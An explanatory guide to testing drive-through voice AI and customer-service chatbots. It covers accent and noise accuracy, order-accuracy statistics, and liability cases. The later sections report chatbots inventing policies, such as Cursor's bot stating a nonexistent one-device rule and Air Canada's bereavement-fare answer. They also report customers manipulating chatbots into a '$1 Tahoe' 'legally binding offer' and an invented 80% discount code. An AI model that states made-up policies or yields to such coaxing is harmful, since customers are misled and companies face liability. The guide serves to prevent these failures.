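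Age and first language also affect accuracy. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Whisper recognised North American accents better than British or Australian ones and native speakers better than non-native speakers, and did less well with children. The 2024 review cites a supplier's finding that errors were most common for speakers aged 60 to 81.

Being misheard also affects how people feel about a service. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition failures left the African American users it studied feeling "othered".

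### Noise, mixed languages and speech impairments

Noise can reduce recognition accuracy much more for some accents than for others. Ginjala and colleagues added noise to recordings until the speech was ten times as powerful as the background. Their best recogniser's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. A company that tests accents in a quiet office and noise with its own staff would miss this difference. At the highest noise levels, gaps between groups often shrank, but only because the recognisers did badly for everyone.

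The type of background sound matters too. Hugging Face found roughly four times as many transcription errors in speech over noise as in speech over music, so a single score for all background sound could hide a serious problem with engine noise.

Customers who switch languages create a different difficulty. In the order "two cheeseburgers sin pickles", "sin" is Spanish for "without". A recogniser set to English might transcribe "sin" correctly, but as an English word, so the next step would have to work out its meaning. Or it might replace "sin" with "and", which reverses the request. Some systems can handle mixed languages, and PYMNTS reports that Checkers & Rally's lets customers switch between English and Spanish within an order.

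Test scores in English don't show whether a product can understand customers who mix languages. τ-Voice, for example, covers only English. Word error rate can also mislead. If a customer says "sin", Spanish for "without", and the recogniser writes "without", the customer gets the right meal but the company records an error. Bilingual staff should write down what each customer meant, and the company should score the order ticket against that.

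Speech impairments need their own tests. A person who stutters may pause in the middle of a word for longer than half a second, and the system may treat the pause as the end of the turn. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may need even longer to find a word. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites a collection of stuttered Chinese speech and a study of how to audit recognisers for people with aphasia, so a company can build its tests on existing work. The company should pay people with these conditions to take part, because adding artificial pauses to a fluent speaker's recording would test only the timing.

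### A test plan

Test recordings should be made at the real site, through the microphone or phone line the system will use. Volunteers can order from cards that show pictures of a meal, so that they choose their own words. A drive-through should record with the engine off and running, in wind and rain, and with passengers talking. A call centre should record calls from mobile phones, on speakerphone and over poor connections.

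Test conversations should include one-word replies, since drive-through customers often answer with just "large" or "no". Scale Labs, which compares voice models using conversations with real users, found that short utterances expose problems with understanding speech.

With the volunteers' consent, the company should keep the original audio and replay it through every new version and every rival product. People in a recording can't react when a system cuts them off, so the test also needs live conversations.

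The test groups should reflect the people who live nearby or call the line, and volunteers should describe their own accent and first language. Equal numbers from each group work better than a random sample. If a group makes up a tenth of customers, 300 random orders would include only about 30 from that group. At a true accuracy of 70%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 200 orders from the group. The 200 orders should come from dozens of people, since 40 orders from each of five volunteers would mostly measure how well the system recognizes those five people.

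Here are invented results for a drive-through where half the orders come from cars with the engine running. The figures show order-taking accuracy.

| Speakers | Share of customers | Engine off | Engine running | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers | 90% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Group with the worst results | 10% | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| All customers | 100% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 92.5% |

At an average accuracy of 92.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70), the system gets about one order in 13 wrong. For a tenth of the customers, it gets three in ten wrong, and they receive 40% of all the wrong orders. With the engine running, its accuracy for this group is only 58%. The company should report that figure next to the average, with the number of orders and speakers it is based on.

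The lowest figure in a large table is partly due to chance. If the company tested 12 combinations of speaker and noise with 50 orders each, and the true accuracy was 90% for all of them, the worst result would typically be about 83%. Retesting the worst combination on a second set of recordings will show whether the problem is real.

Finding out why a voice system got an order wrong takes different tests for different designs. If the system transcribes speech before matching it to the menu, the team can type in what the customer actually said. If the order is still wrong, the menu matching is at fault. If it is right, the error happened earlier, and the team can listen to the audio before and after noise removal and check whether the system cut the customer off. If the model processes audio directly, the team can replay the same order without the noise and, if the model accepts text, compare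 the spoken order with a typed one. The remedy may be as simple as a longer pause setting or a better microphone.

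## Measuring whether orders and answers are right

Tests with volunteers show how well a voice system works with engine noise and different accents. After launch, the company needs to know what share of paying customers get what they asked for. The measured share can vary by several percentage points depending on what counts as a mistake and who checks for mistakes.

### What makes an order right

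Order-taking accuracy measures whether the ticket matches what the customer said, while order accuracy also depends on what the kitchen puts in the bag. To measure both, a tester has to write down the order as spoken, keep the receipt and check what is in the bag.

One Intouch Insight shopper ordered fries and got coleslaw, but didn't look at the receipt until after driving away. Only the receipt could show whether the mistake happened at the speaker or in the kitchen.

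The company should settle its scoring rules before it sees any results. It should score whole orders, because a system that gets each item right 98% of the time gets only about 90% of five-item orders completely right. A seller that counts items can advertise 98% for the same performance. If a customer corrects the system and the ticket ends up right, the order is right, but the company should count the correction separately because it took the customer's time. If an employee had to fix the order, the customer still got good service, but the company should not count the order as a success for the software.

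Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. In the main part of Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), 51% of wrong orders involved a request about ice, and 25% involved the wrong item. Too much ice and the wrong burger each count as one wrong order. A company should keep the strict count but also grade each mistake as trivial, worth fixing or severe. Including an ingredient the customer said they were allergic to would be severe.

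### Who should judge

The company's own logs cover every conversation and cost almost nothing to collect, but they record only what the software entered, so a misheard order can look correct. Logs are more useful for finding mistakes that somebody noticed, because these leave records such as items an employee deleted at the window, remade meals and refunds.

Measuring order-taking accuracy requires people to listen to a random sample of recordings. Reviewing only the orders the system flags would miss wrong orders to which it gave high confidence scores. A reviewer should write down each order before seeing the ticket, because people tend to hear the words they expect. A second reviewer should repeat this for part of the sample. The company should also report how many recordings nobody could make out, since dropping them removes the noisiest cars from the results.

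Complaints often reveal the most expensive mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how common mistakes are. Suppose 500 of 10,000 orders are wrong and one affected customer in 20 complains. The company gets 25 complaints, which looks like an error rate of 0.25% when the true rate is 5%. If a new feedback button raises the share who complain to one in ten, complaints double even though the service hasn't changed.

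Mystery shoppers check the whole order, including the kitchen's work, and can follow the same script at every restaurant. Their main drawback is the price. In 2025, Intouch Insight offered chains 150 visits, together with its full study data, for $11,500, or about $77 a visit. Scripted orders also differ from those of ordinary customers. In one Intouch Insight study, every shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink and asked for a change to the order. Many ordinary customers ask for no changes, so the script probably makes a system look worse than it is. But it also leaves out larger orders, such as those for a family of five, which would be harder.

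A restaurant can measure order accuracy each week from recordings, use mystery shops a few times a year to check the kitchen's work as well, and read complaints to learn which mistakes to look for.

### Why 95% and 89% can describe the same restaurant

Suppose a seller reports that its software enters 95% of orders correctly, and the kitchen then packs 94% of tickets correctly. If nobody fixes the wrong tickets, the share of customers who get what they ordered is

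order accuracy = 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%

By coincidence, 89.3% is also the average that mystery shoppers found across 13 chains, according to Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026). Customers of this restaurant would therefore be no better off than average, even though a buyer comparing the seller's 95% with that average would think the software was almost six points better than the industry.

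Kitchens do make that many mistakes. For Intouch Insight's *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers also placed orders through the apps of Dutch Bros, Chipotle and Wingstop. Nobody could mishear those orders, yet only 90% were right. Some customers had trouble with the apps, so the kitchens may not have caused all the errors. Still, if kitchens at AI drive-throughs also got 90% of orders right, an order accuracy of 83% there would mean the software entered about 92% of orders correctly (0.83 / 0.90). Even when customers ordered from an employee at the counter, Intouch Insight (2026) found an order accuracy of only 92.7% over 753 visits.

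PYMNTS reports that McDonald's plans to check automatically whether the kitchen packed each order correctly, using a new system called ArchIQ that will weigh bags before they leave the window. A scale can reveal a missing burger but probably not a missing slice of onion. If the order-taking software wrongly entered coleslaw and the kitchen packed it, the bag's weight would still match the order as entered.

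People in the industry also confuse accuracy with other measures. In an article on AI drive-throughs, Beckett (2024), who runs sales and marketing at Intouch, cited research in which AI handled over 90% of orders without human help, while human operators were typically 80% to 85% accurate. The first figure is the share of orders that no human had to take over, including any the AI got wrong.

### What mystery shoppers found at AI drive-throughs

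Early results made AI look accurate. In the 2024 drive-through study, shoppers thought they had spoken to an AI on about 66 of 1,651 visits (4%). Order accuracy on those visits was 95%, compared with 89% overall. But this group included only visits where shoppers noticed an AI or mistakenly thought they had.

For the Emerging Experiences study in January 2025, Intouch Insight instead chose restaurants it had confirmed were using the software. Shoppers made 40 lunch or dinner visits to each of three chains, Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's, and order accuracy was 83%. The benchmark was 89%, from the previous summer's study of ten chains.

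The summer studies of 2025 and 2026 each included 2,145 ordinary visits (165 to each of 13 chains) and 120 visits to restaurants using voice AI (40 to each of three chains). Shoppers went at different times of day in June and July and filled in the same questionnaire at both kinds of restaurant.

| Measure | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order accuracy, AI sites | 83% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
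| Order accuracy, benchmark | 89% | 87% | 89.3% |
| Customer had to repeat the order, AI sites | 25% | 34% | Nearly 30% |
| Satisfied customers, AI sites | 93% | 97% | 94.2% |
| Satisfied customers, benchmark | 94% | 91% | 93.8% |
| Staff stepped in, as a share of orders the software started | 23% | 23% | 16% |

In summer 2025, shoppers had to repeat their order on 34% of visits to AI sites, compared with 22% in the main study, although the speaker was clearer at the AI sites. Customisation was involved in 62% of the wrong orders at the AI sites, or about 13 of 21. Intouch Insight calls customisation AI's greatest weakness, but requests about ice alone accounted for half the wrong orders in the main study. Without the receipts, it is hard to tell how often the software missed a request and how often the kitchen ignored it.

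Shoppers were more satisfied at the AI sites (97% against 91%), even though more orders were wrong. Only about four of the 120 shoppers there were dissatisfied, so at least 17 of the 21 who got a wrong order were satisfied anyway. The study suggests speed and novelty as reasons. Paid shoppers may also be more forgiving than ordinary customers. A restaurant that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed most of its wrong orders.

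The software took the whole order on 72% of the AI visits, and 81% of those orders were right. On another 21%, it started the order and an employee took over, and 95% of those orders were right. On the remaining 7%, the software only greeted the customer. The 95% is based on too few orders to show that handovers raise accuracy by 14 points. If all 120 visits count, 21% is about 25 orders, but no whole number of mistakes in 25 gives 95%, so the figure probably comes from about 20 orders with one mistake. A second mistake would have lowered it to about 90%, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

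Employees didn't take over orders at random either. They mostly stepped in when the software couldn't handle a change, answer a question or deal with a sold-out item. Those orders were probably harder than average, which makes the employees' result more impressive, but the result doesn't show what would happen if employees took over the easy ones.

By 2026, order accuracy at the AI sites had reached 90.8%, which is 109 of 120 visits. No whole number of correct orders out of the 92 that the software started, or the 77 it finished, gives that percentage, so the result seems to include 28 orders in which the software took no part. The accuracy of the orders it started could be anywhere from 88%, if all 11 wrong orders were among the 92, to 100%, if none were, and the published results don't narrow that range.

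### Large differences between chains

In January 2025, AI drive-throughs got 93% of orders right at Taco Bell, 80% at Wendy's and 78% at Bojangles. Each figure comes from 40 visits, so Taco Bell's lead over Bojangles is only six orders. The margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, as large as the lead. Shoppers had to repeat themselves on 35% of visits to Wendy's and 20% of visits to each of the other two.

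The ranking changes completely when the chains are compared by how rarely staff had to help. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* gives the same study's intervention rates as 3% for Bojangles, 30% for Taco Bell and 33% for Wendy's. It presents the 3% as a sign of mature technology but leaves out that Bojangles had the lowest order accuracy of the three.

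A low intervention rate can mean that the software handles orders well or that nobody notices its mistakes. Taco Bell's employees stepped in on about 12 of 40 visits, which may partly explain why so many of its orders were right. In January 2025, Bojangles could have claimed a 97% "success rate" by counting every order without employee involvement as a success, even though more than a fifth of its customers got the wrong order. Its 98% figure from October 2026 is for newer software, but without a definition of success, many of those orders could also have been wrong.

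### 77 orders out of 120, or 40%?

Intouch Insight counted 77 completed orders in 2026, which is 64% of all visits but 84% of the 92 orders that the software started. Neither percentage matches the 40% from *QSR Magazine*, a rate that PYMNTS says was double the previous year's.

The count of 77 and the 40% probably come from the same visits, because both cover the same three chains and Sherwood News' *Taco Bell is named the fastest drive-thru for a fifth year* (2025) describes the magazine's 2025 report as a partnership with Intouch. If 40% was double the previous year's rate, the software would have completed only 20% of orders in 2025, but the 2025 study shows it taking the whole order on 72% of visits.

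The magazine may have used a narrower definition. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" among its topics, so one of the two figures might leave out some kinds of automated order. Someone may instead have copied the wrong number. The count of 77 is the better figure to use because it comes from the company that made the visits and is reported with its denominator.

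The 84% figure is more useful for judging the software because it covers only orders the software started. A chain estimating how much work the system will save its staff should start from 64%, and it also needs to know why the software took no part on 28 visits. Some restaurants may have switched it off at busy times, and others may not have had it at all, since Intouch says only that the sites were reported to be using it.

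### What 120 visits can show

For a share p measured over n independent visits, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the summer 2025 sample, 99 orders were correct, or 82.5%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In the summer 2026 sample, 109 were correct, or 90.8%, with a margin of about 5 points. The margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 8.5 points, so the 8.3-point improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If accuracy hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time.

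A real improvement is plausible, since speech models got much better over the same year. But some of the gain may have come from the kitchens, because accuracy also rose in the main study, by 2.4 points. Subtracting that leaves a gain of about 6 points for the AI sites, with a margin of error of almost 9 points.

Comparisons with the main study are no more certain. Intouch says that AI sites trailed on accuracy in 2025 and led in 2026, but both differences are smaller than their margins of error. The 2025 shortfall was 4.4 points, with a margin of about 7, and the 2026 lead was 1.5 points, with a margin of about 5. The shortfall is more believable than the lead because two separate rounds in 2025 found accuracy of about 83%.

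A company would need about 260 visits in each year to have an 80% chance of confirming a true improvement from 82.5% to 90.8%. When accuracy is about 90%, it would need about 380 orders for a margin of error of 3 points, 860 for 2 points and 3,500 for 1 point. The margins are wider if many of the visits are to the same few restaurants.

### Ruling out rare but severe errors

Average accuracy is almost useless for detecting errors that happen once in 1,000 conversations. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe error, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is 0.999 to the power of n, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 conversations. A company that reviews 3,000 conversations and finds no severe error can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

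As a rule of thumb, if n conversations contain no errors, the error rate is unlikely to be above 3/n. For 120 mystery shops, that limit is 2.5%, or one customer in 40. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 shops, which would cost about $230,000 at $77 a visit, so most companies will have to use recordings or transcripts instead.

One severe error among the 3,000 conversations doesn't prove that the system's severe error rate is worse than 1 in 1,000, but the company would then need about 4,700 conversations in total, with no second error, to reach the same conclusion. Even a good system, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing the original test by making at least one severe error in 3,000 conversations.

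The measurement has to use separate conversations with real customers. Replaying 30 test calls 100 times each would show how consistently the software handles those 30 calls, but not how it handles other requests. If the company changes the model or the menu partway through, the earlier conversations become weaker evidence of how well the current system works.

### Scoring a chatbot's answers

A company should score both a chatbot's answer and any action that should follow it, such as a refund. It should check the answer against the policy in force on the day the chatbot gave it, then check the payment or booking records a few days later to see whether the action was carried out correctly.

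As with recordings, reviewers should work out the right answer before reading the chatbot's. An answer that leaves out an important condition, such as a deadline for returns, should count as wrong even if every sentence in it is true. A mistake at a drive-through does little harm if the customer corrects it before paying, but a wrong answer in a chat stays on the customer's screen, and the customer may act on it before a later message corrects it. Reviewers should therefore score every answer in the conversation, not only the last one.

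Chats handed over to a person need their own category, separate from right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 200 chats. It answers 160, of which 144 are right, and hands over 40, of which 30 needed a person. It is right in 90% of the chats it answers (144 of 160). It answers 72% of all chats correctly (144 of 200), and it either answers correctly or rightly hands over 87% (174 of 200). A seller could honestly quote any of these as the chatbot's accuracy, so the buyer should ask for the counts behind the figure.

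Companies can use a second language model to grade every chat, but they need to measure the grader's mistakes. If 500 of 10,000 chats contain a wrong answer, a grader that catches 90% of those and flags 5% of the good chats will flag 450 bad chats and 475 good ones. The measured error rate would be 9.25% when the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the flagged chats would be fine. To correct the total, people should check random samples of both the flagged and the passed chats.

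When a grader misses severe errors, the test for them is also weaker. If the grader catches nine in ten, 3,000 chats without a flag rule out only a severe error rate above about 1 in 900. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,300 chats without a flag.

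## Preventing false answers and promises the company must honour

A customer may have bought a ticket because of a chatbot's false answer by the time a reviewer marks it wrong, so companies need to catch false answers before customers read them. Courts and regulators have begun to decide who pays when companies fail to do this.

### How a chatbot comes to state a policy that doesn't exist

A language model picks words because they are likely to come next, without checking whether the result is true, as TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains. Refund policies tend to look alike, so a model asked about a rule it has never seen may fill in a typical deadline, such as "within 90 days". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of gap-filling "confabulation" and points out that customers take the result for a real policy because it comes through the company's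 own support channel.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant parts of the company's documents along with each question. Software first cuts the documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it into numbers too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them.

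Good source material makes a large difference. The models in the booking experiment by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues invented nothing when they had valid data, but they made up details more often after a result from the wrong domain than after no match. A bad match can therefore be worse than none, and a search for the closest passages will return one when no passage answers the question, unless the company sets a minimum score.

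A chatbot can also give a false answer when its documents are accurate. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, whether its managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. In its next two answers, it gave the directors two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, took the company to court, and the judgment records that Aesthetify's website had never called the two directors specialists. The site had advertised other doctors at the practice as specialists, so the model may have attributed their qualification to the directors.

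### Cursor's invented login rule

Support documents don't help a bot explain a fault that the company hasn't noticed yet. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them asked support why and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription", according to eWeek. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such rule. Michael Truell, a co-founder, blamed AI hallucination and a bug in the code that manages logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. A help page could hardly have explained a new bug, and a security rule was a plausible reason for the logouts.

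The false explanation gave users who had hit an annoying bug a reason to cancel. Many programmers work on several machines, and Reddit users took the email as confirmation that the policy had changed. Fortune wrote of "a wave of cancellations", while dev.ua mentions several users who said on Reddit that they were cancelling. A Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit three hours later.

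Truell apologised and said that Cursor now labelled AI replies to support emails. A label would have told the user that Sam wasn't a person, but the rule it stated would still have been false. To prevent the false answer, Cursor would have needed the bot to pass on to staff any report of odd behaviour that no help page explained.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

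Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip.

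Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced rate on November 17, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Finally, it relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline never supplied the relevant text.

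Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must reasonably have relied on it, and the customer must have suffered a loss as a result. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found all five. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

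Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. (The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, although writers often present the case as an AI hallucination. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have displayed a script that an employee had written wrongly or forgotten to update, and a better language model would not have prevented that.

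### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. Other tribunals and courts can follow it but don't have to. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. For example, the tribunal didn't specify how much testing would count as reasonable care. Even so, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, start from the ruling when they discuss the same question for South African companies.

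The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court treated the chatbot as a tool the company used to talk to customers. After the association complained, Aesthetify had told the model to answer neutrally about specialists and added a filter that suppressed the word "Facharzt" (specialist). The court took this as proof that the company could control the answers. It added that Aesthetify should have controlled them before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications.

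Aesthetify lost the case even though it switched the chatbot off as soon as the complaint arrived, corrected it and admitted the mistake. It wouldn't sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the mistake happened again, and it now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each new breach. The association won without showing that any patient had lost money, because the case was about misleading advertising, not compensation. The judgment wasn't final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

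The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus, insisted that it existed and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The court held that the promise didn't bind the developer, because an AI cannot act as a company's agent. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that providers have won when they gave clear warnings and used safeguards such as retrieval. However, this case involved a general-purpose app and a question unrelated to the developer's own business. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares has a much better reason to trust the answer.

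DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. A California law, AB 316, stops companies from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

British companies have clearer instructions. The CMA, the country's competition and consumer regulator, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. That applies even if another company designed the agent, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*.

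### Customers who talk a chatbot into an offer

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. A fully equipped Tahoe cost more than $76,000. The dealership didn't honour the deal and shut the chatbot down, according to the AI Incident Database. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the chatbot, which Fullpath supplied and which used OpenAI's GPT-4, also recommended a rival vehicle, the Ford F-150.

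A month later, a customer who couldn't get news of a parcel persuaded the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The chatbot hadn't made an offer, so the incident damaged only DPD's reputation.

On Reddit, the owner of a small British online shop described a more expensive dispute. According to dev.ua, a customer spent an hour talking to the shop's chatbot about percentages until it made up a code for a 25% discount, which it then raised to 80%. The code didn't work, but the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds anyway and threatened to sue when it didn't arrive. The owner refunded the customer rather than honour the discount. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses the case in terms of apparent authority, the rule that a company can be bound by an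 agent who only seemed to have its permission. The hour of coaxing would make it hard for the customer to argue that the discount seemed genuine.

BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", made a mistaken offer without being manipulated by the customer. In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked whether the dealership would buy back a 2021 BMW X3, and Quinn offered C$27,162.79 by text message. A sales consultant soon called to withdraw the offer. The chatbot had confused Giacomelli's loan balance with the buyback price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). About C$7,000 was reportedly at stake, and the dealership honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

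The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* argues that Canadian law was on Giacomelli's side because of the Moffatt decision, but this is less certain than the article suggests. Moffatt got compensation for money already spent because of a false answer, whereas Giacomelli still had the car when the dealership withdrew its offer and would probably have had to prove that the text messages formed a contract.

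The companies paid when the promise was believable and the customer had asked an ordinary question, but not for the $1 Tahoe or the 80% discount. No court has yet decided how to distinguish promises a company must honour from those it can refuse, and the Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is liable for answers that a customer provokes with leading questions.

### Controlling what the model can answer from

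A company should start by giving each policy one approved, official version, an employee responsible for it and a date for its next review. The website and the chatbot should both draw on that version. This would prevent a contradiction between the two like Air Canada's, whether the chatbot's replies are scripted or generated by a language model. The main drawback is the staff time required, because someone has to update the text before a new policy takes effect.

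For rules that customers rely on when they spend money, the chatbot can display the approved wording verbatim. The model chooses a passage but doesn't rewrite it, so it can't drop a condition or change a deadline. The answers will sound stiffer, and the model can still choose the wrong passage. The perfect score with valid data in the booking experiment is encouraging, but those models only had to report database results. A long refund policy full of exceptions is harder to apply, so the company should test questions whose answers depend on an exception.

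The next safeguard is to have the chatbot decline to answer when it finds no suitable source. The software can require a minimum match between the question and a source passage, or a second model can check whether the passages support every claim in a draft answer. Both methods will block some answers that would have been correct, and the second also makes customers wait a little longer.

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions and the company's documents cover 900 of them. If the model invents an answer to 34% of the other 100, the experiment's rate for cases with no match, 34 customers get a made-up policy. Suppose a check then stops 90 of the 100 unanswerable questions but also 5% of the answerable ones. About three customers would still get a made-up policy (34% of the remaining 10), and staff would receive 135 questions, including 45 the chatbot could have handled. Whether the check is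 worthwhile depends on how much a false answer costs the company. The 34% comes from small models without special instructions, so a company should measure its own rate by asking questions it knows its documents don't cover.

The test should include the questions customers are most likely to ask, even if they seem too obvious to test. Aesthetify could have found its mistake by asking its own chatbot whether its directors were specialists. The test should also include a few questions with false premises, such as "Why did you introduce the one-device rule?", because a model may explain a rule that doesn't exist instead of correcting the premise.

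### Checking and limiting promises outside the model

Telling the model not to offer discounts is weak protection because a customer can argue with it at length. Ordinary code is a better safeguard because it applies the same rule however the customer words the request. Before the customer sees a reply, the code can check any prices, percentages and deadlines against a table of approved values. If the model writes "90 days" and the table has no such deadline for that fare, the code holds the reply back. BMW Toronto could have used a rule that sent any offer well above the car's valuation to an employee.

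Such rules catch only the errors someone anticipated. Aesthetify's filter blocks "Facharzt", but a chatbot could mislead patients just as badly by calling someone a "board-certified surgeon". The filter also blocks the word when a doctor really is a specialist. Before switching a rule on, a company can test it on a few thousand replies without blocking any, then count how many it would have blocked and how many of those were wrong. This count matters because the public evidence for this kind of rule is mostly single cases, which don't show how often it blocks a correct answer.

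The company also has to limit what the chatbot may offer. A simple limit is to let it quote only list prices and published promotions. If it may give vouchers as an apology, they need a maximum value, a limit per customer and a total budget. With only a $20 maximum per voucher, a chatbot that handles 10,000 chats a month could give away $200,000. A monthly budget of $2,000 prevents this, although some customers with a fair claim will have to wait for an employee once it runs out.

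Removing a chatbot's power to act doesn't stop it from making promises. The Watsonville chatbot couldn't sell a car, and the British shop's checkout rejected the invented code, but both companies still had to deal with a written offer. The limits therefore have to cover what the chatbot writes as well as what it can do.

### Labels and transcripts

A clear AI label prevents customers from thinking that an employee with authority has made them a promise. The CMA advises businesses to consider whether they need a label to avoid misleading customers (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Giving the AI a human first name undermines the label, and both "Sam" and "Quinn" led to confusion. A label takes almost no work to add, although some customers will ask for a person as soon as they see it.

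Labels do much less to protect a company from liability. The Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's argument that customers know to check an AI's answers. It said many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans, but cited no measurements. Warnings carried more weight in China. A company that operates in several countries should use a label and still assume it will have to stand by what the chatbot tells customers.

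Stored transcripts show what the chatbot wrote, though they can't prevent the first false answer. In the Air Canada case, the main evidence of the chatbot's words was the customer's screenshot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. A useful record includes the whole conversation, the passages that the software retrieved, the version of the model and its instructions, and the policy in force that day. Without the retrieved passages, the company may not be able to tell whether the search or the model caused the error. Transcripts contain personal data, so the company also has to restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

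According to Which?, the CMA suggests that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the conversations. Reading chats at random can take weeks to turn up a rare mistake. If one chat in 500 contains an invented policy, an employee who reads 100 chats a week has about an 18% chance of seeing one in a given week and a 55% chance over four weeks. Reviewers would do better to spend part of their time on chats about refunds, prices and deadlines, where a false answer is most likely to cost someone money.

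Once an employee finds a false answer, the company can search the transcripts for every other customer who received it. Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. With a searchable record, the airline could also have written to anyone else who had read about the 90 days and was about to book a flight.

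## Handing customers to a person and keeping their trust

Many safeguards against wrong orders and false answers end with a handover to an employee. This works only if the employee answers soon, knows what has happened so far and can solve the problem.

### A handover from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells the online shop's chatbot that a parcel marked as delivered never arrived. The shop has put missing parcels on a fixed list of topics that always go to a person. The shop also needs three other triggers for handing over problems the list doesn't cover.

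| Trigger | Rule | How it fails | Measure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic on a fixed list | Hand over missing parcels, suspected fraud and bereavements | The customer describes the problem in unexpected words | Share of listed topics that reached a person, in a random sample of all chats |
| Request for a person | Hand over at the first request | The chatbot keeps asking for a reason | Number of requests before the handover |
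| Repeated misunderstanding | Hand over after two failed attempts | The count restarts when the chatbot rewords its question | Failed attempts per chat, including chats that customers abandoned |
| Distress | Offer a person at the first clear sign | The software reacts only to swearing or capital letters | Messages between the first sign and the offer |

A customer who asks for a person shouldn't have to explain why, because the chatbot may fail to understand the explanation too.

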